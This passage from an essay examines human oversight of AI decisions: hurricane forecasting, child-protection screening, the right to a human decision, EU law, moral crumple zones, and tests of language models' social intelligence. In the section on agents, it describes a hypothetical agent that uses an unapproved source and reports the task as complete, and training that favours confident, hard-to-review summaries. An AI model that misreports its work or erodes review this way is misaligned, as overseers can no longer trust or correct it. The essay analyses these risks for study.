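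DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error of the 2025 Atlantic season, beating the official forecast, in a comparison by former NHC branch chief James Franklin (Michigan Public, 2025). It did so again in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports Franklin's figures through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days and roughly matched the official forecasts of wind strength.

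Little of the 2026 evidence came from the Atlantic. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, compared with averages of 14 and seven, while the Pacific had a record number of storms. DeepMind's lead also varies from storm to storm. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, slides from NOAA rate its track forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

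Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, struck Destin, Florida, in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. Two days before landfall, the NHC moved its forecast track east but kept it west of the DeepMind average (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Two leading physics-based systems predicted landfall a day or more too late. The NHC's blend of models predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

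The NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output when they made these forecasts, yet they predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model alone. On a simple reading of Moor, the NHC should publish the model's track unchanged.

The NHC aims for more than low track error. Models can shift sharply from one run to the next, and forecasters prefer gradual changes because officials use each update to order evacuations. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, Lowry reports, DeepMind's forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones, although their track errors were substantially smaller. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. That may be worthwhile, since people who have twice prepared to evacuate for nothing may stay home the third time. But steadiness can also be measured by how far a forecast moves between updates, and a programmer could make a model somewhat steadier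 by averaging successive runs. This is a reason to score forecasts on both accuracy and steadiness, and a human forecaster would then have to beat the smoothed model on both.

Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, gives other reasons in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists decide which models best fit a given storm, and they use live aircraft and satellite data to determine its current structure, which an algorithm's track forecast does not do. Specialists have an information advantage as long as the models lack those data. The case for choosing models by judgment is weaker, because the best intensity results in Franklin's 2026 figures came from HCCA, a formula that combines good models and corrects their biases as it goes.

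People still need to score the forecasts. The European weather center's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past climate. Anyone who trusted it on wind speed because of its record on track would have badly underestimated how strong storms were. Forecasters also told Meszaros that they were uneasy about not knowing why a model is right. They have more reason to want an explanation than Moor's bettor does while he is winning, because it could help them recognize a storm for which the record is a poor guide.

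### From storms to families

A hurricane's path does not depend on the forecast, everyone agrees where the storm went, and the forecast can be checked within days. Decisions about people seldom have all these advantages. The studies of clinical prediction show that formulas can do well outside weather forecasting, but those studies could include only outcomes that somebody had recorded.

Often the outcome is known only for some cases. Suppose screeners investigate 600 of 1,000 reports and close 400. A model would also select 600 for investigation, but it would replace 150 of the screeners' choices with 150 of the reports they closed. The county knows that 15 of the replaced cases ended with a court removing the child. The model finds more such cases only if over 15 of the 150 closed reports would have ended the same way after an investigation. Nobody knows how many would have, because no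 investigator went to those homes. Some of the children may be reported again, but those who aren't may be either safe or unnoticed. The county could estimate that number by investigating a random sample of closed reports, but this would intrude on families whom its own staff had decided to leave alone. Bail decisions have the same gap, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date.

The decision can also change the outcome. An investigator may arrange drug treatment for a parent, and the child then stays safely at home. In the records, that family looks like a false alarm, though the high score may have been right and the visit may have been what helped. The NHC's error figures don't have this problem because a forecast doesn't change the storm's path.

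The hardest problem is that people disagree about which outcome is right. Two counties could accept the same forecast that a child has a 30 percent chance of removal and still disagree about whether to investigate, because they differ on how much an unnecessary investigation harms a family. This is a decision under fuzzy standards by Moor's own test, so the justifications matter as well as the record. Allegheny County's score can have a good record as a forecast, but it includes no justification for investigating a particular family. Someone still has to supply one, either for each family or in a rule that covers them all.

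## The case that people are owed a human decision

Some people accept that machines can have the better record and still want a person to decide. Suppose Allegheny County had a system that forecast harm as accurately as its best screener and could question an estranged father as tactfully as she does. On this view, the family would still have a right to a human decision, because who decides matters as well as how good the decision is. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concludes that none of them justifies it in general.

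### Someone to answer for the decision

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does if that person could control it and foresee its behavior. A system that learns from data may do things that neither its programmers nor its operators could have predicted. If it closes a report and a child is then injured, the programmers can say they only wrote the learning procedure, and the county can say it bought a well-tested product. If a person decides to close the report, that person made the choice and could have chosen differently.

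The usual reply is that institutions are already held responsible for harms they did not foresee. A hospital pays for a nurse's mistake even if no manager could have predicted it, and manufacturers are often liable for defective products even without proof that anyone was careless. A legislature could likewise require the county to compensate families, explain each decision and repair the system. This would still leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which injured people look for a wrongdoer and find none. If the purpose of blame is to prevent the next injury, a liable county is better placed to do that than a screener. But a payment from the county's insurer doesn't replace remorse, if that is what someone owes the parents.

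Even so, this argument doesn't show that a person must approve each decision. A named official who chose the cutoff and accepted responsibility for the system's results could be answerable without reviewing any files. And a screener who confirms scores she cannot check may be blamed for outcomes she didn't control. Requiring approval makes someone properly accountable only if that person has real control over the outcome.

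### Someone to reason with

Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. The refusal was a mistake, discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Taylor had information about herself that the system lacked, and she needed a person she could give it to.

Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that it supports a general right. Some people who were rightly refused will also appeal and win. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of those 100 applicants appeal, and a reviewer approves 45 of them. Another 300 applicants who were rightly refused also appeal. Total errors fall from 100 to 85 if the reviewer mistakenly approves 30 of these, but rise to 115 if she mistakenly approves 60. Huq argues that we should be concerned with the overall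 mix of errors rather than one person's case.

Both kinds of error count as equally bad in that total. If wrongly refusing a family a home is twice as bad as wrongly granting one, the review does more good than harm even when the reviewer mistakenly approves 60 people. Defenders of the right to a human decision can also reject the arithmetic. A low error rate across all applicants does not answer Taylor's complaint that she could have corrected the mistake about her and nobody would listen.

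It is less obvious that the listener must be human. A language model can read a typed explanation and change its recommendation, so if reasons matter only for the information they contain, a machine that responds to them properly is enough. The argument for a human also depends on people being owed a listener who can be emotionally moved, someone who, for example, understands both that a person would lose their home and why that matters. Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

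Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have her petition read by someone who could grant one. Whether a machine could be that reader depends on whether mercy requires compassion or only the discretion to reduce a penalty. If it requires compassion, accurately predicting how the prisoner will behave is not a substitute for it.

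The agency also has to give the person reasons for its decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. The claimant would get a signed page of reasons, but in five minutes a referee can do little more than check that the reasons sound plausible, which is different from being persuaded by them. This does little for a claimant who wanted someone to weigh her case, even though there is a human in the loop.

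A person can also be given a hearing after the decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest decisions by AI, modeled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. A successful appeal with back pay may repair most of the harm from a late benefit payment, but no court can give back the months a family spent apart after a child was removed. Contestability is therefore a better reason for requiring human review before a decision takes effect when that decision is hard to reverse, as critical decisions are by definition. Even then, a person need not hear every case. Except in an emergency, an agency could tell the family the system's proposed decision and give them two weeks to ask for a human decision before it takes effect.

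### Being judged by a machine

The objection from dignity is that judging a person by machine treats them as only an instance of a pattern, when they are more than that. Huq first replies that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything by itself. He cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions.

Huq's second reply is that human decisions can be humiliating too. An applicant at an overloaded welfare office may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her on sight and rank her in a few minutes. A machine is impersonal and does not gossip. Huq mentions that some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and he suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same relief.

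This is a good answer to the claim that machines make people feel worse, and researchers could test it office by office. It is a weaker answer to the view that dignity is about status, because on that view a person can be slighted without feeling it, as when a court decides a case in secret and happens to get it right. The person is owed judgment by someone who belongs to the same moral community and could be judged in return. Surveys of users' comfort cannot refute this view, but it implies that human review can also fail to respect dignity. An official who approves 200 files a day without reading them belongs to the moral community but shows the people in those files no recognition. The dignity argument therefore requires a person's attention, and an official can give little of it to each case when there are thousands to decide.

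### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. Huq uses the term more broadly. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details of those last requirements for later work.

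Such a right would have helped Taylor if the fault in her background check affected many people, because a court could order the agency to repair the system for all of them. It would have helped her less if the error affected only her. Calibration is measured across thousands of cases, so an applicant can't judge it from one refusal. Enforcing the right would therefore require auditors with access to the records.

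The two rights conflict less than Huq's framing suggests. He limits machine decisions to high-volume tasks with enough past data to support a forecast, and excludes questions with an ethical component. Those limits exclude many trials, and would leave a judge to decide whether to take a child from her mother. His argument applies more directly to the forecast the screener uses. A family could reasonably demand both a sound forecast and a person to make the decision it informs.

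Others have since taken up his proposal. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates it as a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. Adam-Prassl (2026) argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the existing European right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should foster human agency by means other than putting a person in the loop.

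### What people say they want

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of whether people want machines to make moral decisions. Participants objected to this in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the outcome was good. Few of them had talked to a capable language model, so the studies are best read as a record of attitudes before such systems became common.

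*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 777 people in the United States, found a similar preference in most of the cases it covered. Between April and August 2025, each participant considered one of four decisions and rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make it. Participants significantly preferred a human for hiring, mortgages and prison sentences, but showed no significant preference for medical insurance. Those who favored humans mentioned human judgment, grasp of context and ability to consider things that numbers leave out. These are partly beliefs about who decides better, so the survey doesn't show how many would still want a person if the machine were equally good.

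A survey in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for AI to mirror human reasoning, held accuracy equal but compared only different kinds of AI. In its US sample, 86.6 percent could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI that reasons like a human. One such situation was enough for a yes, but the result does suggest that most people care about how decisions are made as well as how often they are right.

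People can be happy to take advice from a machine. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 people, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, though neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. But the participants still made the decision themselves, unlike a defendant being sentenced.

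Preferences like these can justify letting people opt out where they bear the risk themselves. A patient who wants a doctor to choose her treatment, knowing that a machine would choose slightly better, risks her own health, whereas a parent who demands a human screener may be risking a child's safety. Preferences also matter politically. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the justifications for recognizing new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Voters may also legitimately choose a somewhat less accurate process that they trust.

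But a majority's preference doesn't show that any individual has been wronged, and following it can do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. A right based only on people's discomfort would also disappear if the discomfort did, and Huq suggests that what seems dehumanizing to people today may seem ordinary to their children.

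### What the law requires

The best-known legal right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article therefore often guarantees human involvement only after the automated decision has been made, and only for people who request it.

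Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might escape it by having an employee click "approve". Courts have closed part of this loophole. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, after finding that the company's human involvement was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said it only produced scores and left the decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to a European child protection office whose screeners drew strongly on a score like Allegheny's.

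In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that such a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Neither ruling settles how carefully a human must review a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

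Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains a narrower clarification, under which a company could automate a decision that a contract makes necessary even if a human could also have made it. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, but Parliament does not expect to have its own until February. The present Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

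Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

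Article 14 does not yet bind most of the systems that make or inform critical decisions. It was due to apply to them from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on July 27. The regulation postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follows a separate timetable.

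Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer's software may still approve treatment by itself, so the law requires a human decision only when the outcome goes against the patient. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge may consult the score but must have other grounds for the decision.

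### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public over how much people should hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to systems far more intelligent than people. Mills linked this to remarks in February by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to the view that accuracy does not settle who should decide. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people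 to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. In his view, governing must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, however efficient a machine might be, but automating some tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, could save lives. He would still limit automation where it threatens severe job losses or lets AI develop its successors without enough supervision. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he added that people may want to do some things themselves even if AI does them better, to keep their understanding of important matters.

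The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. But the distinction makes those remarks easier to reconcile with his denial, since a car that brakes by itself makes a life-critical decision without governing anyone. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" as slogans while building much the same products. The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned Amodei's appeal to democracy in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), objecting that nobody voted for the race to build such systems.

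Many critical decisions fit both sides of Amodei's distinction. Deciding whether to remove a child from a family is a well-defined task in which someone reads a file, applies a statute and issues an order. It also exercises the state's power over a family that never agreed to it. Applying the distinction here therefore means asking whether a decision exercises authority over someone, as well as whether the task is well defined. A self-driving car's decisions mostly would not exercise such authority, but an automated order to remove a child would. An insurer's refusal to pay for surgery is harder to classify, because the patient signed a contract but may have had little choice of insurer.

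A series of automated tasks can also amount to governing. Huq points out that relying on machines alone lowers the cost of using a state power, so requiring a human decision limits its use. A county might automate screening reports, then scheduling visits, then drafting court petitions. No single step would put a machine in charge of the county. But once an investigation takes almost no staff time, the county could investigate several times as many families even though no official or voter decided that it should.

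## The case that a human in the loop gives false assurance

Requiring a human decision can slow the automation of state power, but it can also speed it up. An agency that could not persuade the public to let software decide alone may win approval by promising that an employee will make the final decision. Some critics who share the worry about machines reject human-in-the-loop control because they think this promise is usually empty and shields bad systems from scrutiny.

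### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents from around the world. Green defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. Allegheny County, one of those that stress discretion, wrote that its screening tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgment.

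Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them. They defer to wrong recommendations, and when they do override the system, they tend to make its decisions worse. He thinks this is partly because an agency usually buys a system that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which diagnostic software is right about 90 percent of patients and the doctors overseeing it are right about 80 percent. Out of 100 patients, the doctors would have to find the software's ten mistakes. If they corrected five of them but also reversed five of the 90 correct diagnoses, the number of correct diagnoses would not change.

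Green himself cites an exception to this part of the argument, an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Other offices may do equally well, so his claim is a reason to test each arrangement but doesn't settle whether any particular one works.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency expects its staff to override a system often because it is inaccurate, it should improve the system or stop using it. His main example is the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores. The court worried about the scores' errors, but upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that changes no sentences is useless, while one that does change them leaves the court's worry unanswered. This contradiction is weaker than he suggests, since a score could change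 some sentences without being the only ground for any. But the court would then have had to ask, as Green wanted, whether this score was good enough to change a sentence.

### How a right to adjust raises demand

The chance to adjust an algorithm's estimate can make people more willing to use it. In an experiment at ETH Zurich, described by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students predicted other people's results on a math test from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers picked human estimates that almost matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. Students who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66 percent of the time. That figure was seven percentage points higher among students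 who could adjust the estimate, and these students also felt more confident in their predictions.

The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they changed it by less. However, the students worked from brief profiles, whereas a screener may have spoken to the caller and learned something the model lacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people like being able to adjust predictions than that professionals would adjust them badly.

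According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people affected by AI decisions feel more comfortable when a human takes part. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor signed it, even if the doctor could neither explain nor change it. Wilson and colleagues call the commercial use of this effect "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They advise anyone told that a system has a human in the loop to ask what effect that person has and who has shown it.

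### The moral crumple zone

Finally, Green argues that oversight shifts blame from the leaders who choose a system to the employees who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief cited "sloppy" work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not decided that Detroit should use the system.

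In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one pilot raised it. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and when it reached 41, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning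 stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots, who, according to French investigators, had lost "cognitive control." Elish grants that they made mistakes and that the plane could have recovered. But Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Under certification rules, an autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed when the handover goes wrong.

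Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often it does. In one case she describes, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the blame fell on the manufacturer instead. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the unfairness to operators is a reason to assign responsibility differently rather than to remove the autopilot.

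Operators may not accept the responsibility that others assign to them. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less than overseers who had one, and saw themselves as less of a cause of a drone crash. An agency might therefore hold an employee responsible who doesn't feel responsible, and lose the extra care it hoped to gain. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the person do, because the arrangement's failures are often outside that person's control.

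### What the person is there for

Critics and defenders of oversight often have different roles for the human in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine. A person may correct the system's mistakes, take over in an emergency, give reasons that justify the decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or answer for it afterwards. They may also slow the process down or help people deal with the system. A "warm body" role preserves a human job, and a "stand-in" role is meant to show that somebody has done something about the problem.

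Green's evidence about bad overrides counts mainly against the corrective role. It doesn't weaken the claim that a mother is owed a hearing regardless of its effect on accuracy. A reviewer who agrees with every recommendation could still slow the process, as long as she takes her time. But the roles can conflict. A reviewer who must answer for a mistake has a motive to follow the system, because she can then say she relied on it. And if a rule requires "human oversight" without naming a role, no one can tell whether the reviewer is doing the job.

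Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for adding a person wherever an algorithm is weak and people are strong, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, as governments already do with railroads and nuclear reactors. They take no position on which decisions machines should make.

### Agents and general-purpose AI

Two papers from 2026 argue that newer systems make oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues blame how developers design agents. An agent produces plans, written reasoning and requests to other programs faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks the user for permission. After enough permission requests, users approve them without paying attention. The agent's own account of its work may not help either. If the agent in the county's office couldn't get a child's school records, it might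 use another source and report the task as complete.

The same paper also describes how training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to improve the system. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would be harder to review critically. No developer would have to intend this. The paper presents the cycle as a possibility and does not report observing it from start to finish. It uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to cover both this cycle and the evidence of deskilling.

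Mitchell and colleagues still think better design could make human review work. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's. The agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, and employers could bar anyone who gains from an approval from giving it. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to check whether reviewers notice them, but warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

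*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* raises a problem that better design would not obviously solve. Suppose a language model summarizes 40 witness statements for a detective. She can't know whether it left out the one that supports the suspect's alibi unless she reads the statements herself, and then she no longer needs the summary. The paper concludes that a police force can save time with such a system only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, and that promising both time savings and full oversight is incoherent.

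That conclusion is too strong for some errors. Checking can be much quicker than doing the work. For example, when the summary quotes a witness, the detective can look up the page. The conclusion is right about omissions, which leave nothing to look up. The force could have someone read every statement in one case out of 20 to estimate how often summaries leave out something important. This would help oversee the system as a whole, but it would do nothing for a suspect in the other 19 cases. The paper recommends that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks, and that they prefer narrower tools where those exist.

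### Evidence before use

Green would require an institution to justify an algorithm before using it, first by showing in writing that it suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, and an algorithm may inform them only if rigorous research shows that it helps. The institution would have to test its staff and the algorithm together, at first in a laboratory, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

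Green wants people to make critical decisions. He would have a person decide whether to investigate a family, for example, because that decision requires discretion. But he rejects citing that person's involvement as a reason to trust the software.

A drawback of his proposal is that it places the burden of proof on the algorithm and leaves existing practice in place. If a county's screeners miss many children in danger, they will go on missing them while the county runs its experiments. Where nobody knows the outcomes, as with many closed reports, his proposal defaults to human judgment, even though human judgment has never passed the same test.

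### Four conditions for effective oversight

Defenders of oversight reply that it works under the right conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the evidence is mixed and that human operators have caught automated errors. They take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person does this effectively only if she has all of the following:

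1. **Causal power:** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
2. **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the system and the case to recognize a risk and see what would reduce it.
3. **Self-control:** She can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that her mind wanders.
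4. **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim, such as meeting a quota.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and a moral crumple zone is a job in which a person takes the blame without meeting all three.

Allegheny's supervisors clearly have causal power, since they can close a report whatever its score. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to explain overrides, like the one in the county's 2019 rules, can discourage people from making them. The supervisors' epistemic access is harder to judge, because they can read the file but the score doesn't show which facts produced it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that professionals also learn by consulting one another, and that a confident answer from a machine may make them less likely to ask a colleague. Supervisors' self-control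 depends on their workload, and fear of blame can interfere with their intentions. Employers can make the work more satisfying, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from doing the work badly.

Sterz and colleagues don't estimate how often workplaces meet the four conditions or specify how fully a reviewer must meet them. If each condition held in 80 percent of reviews, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 percent. The true figure could be higher, because a single cause such as overwork can undermine several conditions in the same review. An employer could learn more by planting files with known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many its reviewers catch. A low count would not show which condition was missing, but it would be reason enough to stop calling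 those reviewers a safeguard.

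## Whether current AI systems lack social intelligence

Researchers test language models for social intelligence by giving them stories about people and comparing their answers with ones that experts or ordinary people have agreed on. Moor thought competence was a matter for evidence, so he would have let such results settle whether current AI systems lack social intelligence, which is the first premise of the argument for human-in-the-loop control. The results would have mattered little to Weizenbaum, because he objected to machines making critical decisions however skilled they became.

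Language models do very well on many written tests of understanding other people. Their results vary much more when they have to act on that understanding, which social intelligence also requires.

### Tests on which language models beat people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports the results of six models on five standard tests. The models were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. They averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. In one item, Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The test taker must pick the most likely cause: forgetting the office keys, hearing laughter, seeing a barking dog behind a fence, or hearing footsteps in a dark alley, which is the correct answer.

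The human average comes from the studies that first validated the tests, not from people tested alongside the models. The models may also have seen some of the published items in training. But ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests, and when 467 people took old and new versions, the two were equally difficult. A model that had only memorized the answers could not easily have written such tests. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* notes that the tests use tidy written scenarios and come from Australia and Switzerland. The results therefore provide little evidence about messy conversations or other cultures.

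Situational judgment tests, which employers use to select staff, come closer to testing judgment about what someone should do. *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes one that researchers at the German Aerospace Center gave to five chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot jobs. For each of 12 difficult social situations, test takers had to pick the best and worst of four possible responses. A panel of 109 experts had supplied the answer key. Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant outscored the applicants on average, while ChatGPT and Google Gemini did at least as well as them. However, Gemini sometimes rated the same response best in one run and worst in another.

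Models can also estimate what behavior people consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Americans rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, and GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.89). They differed from the averages by 0.68 points, less than the ratings of any of the 555 participants did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96 percent of the participants.

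Weizenbaum thought that some social knowledge comes only from having a body and living among people. These models had no bodies and had not lived among people, so much of that knowledge must be recoverable from text. But some of their mistakes look like the kind he expected. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, probably because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people see mumbling there as the considerate way to talk.

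### Stating a belief and using it

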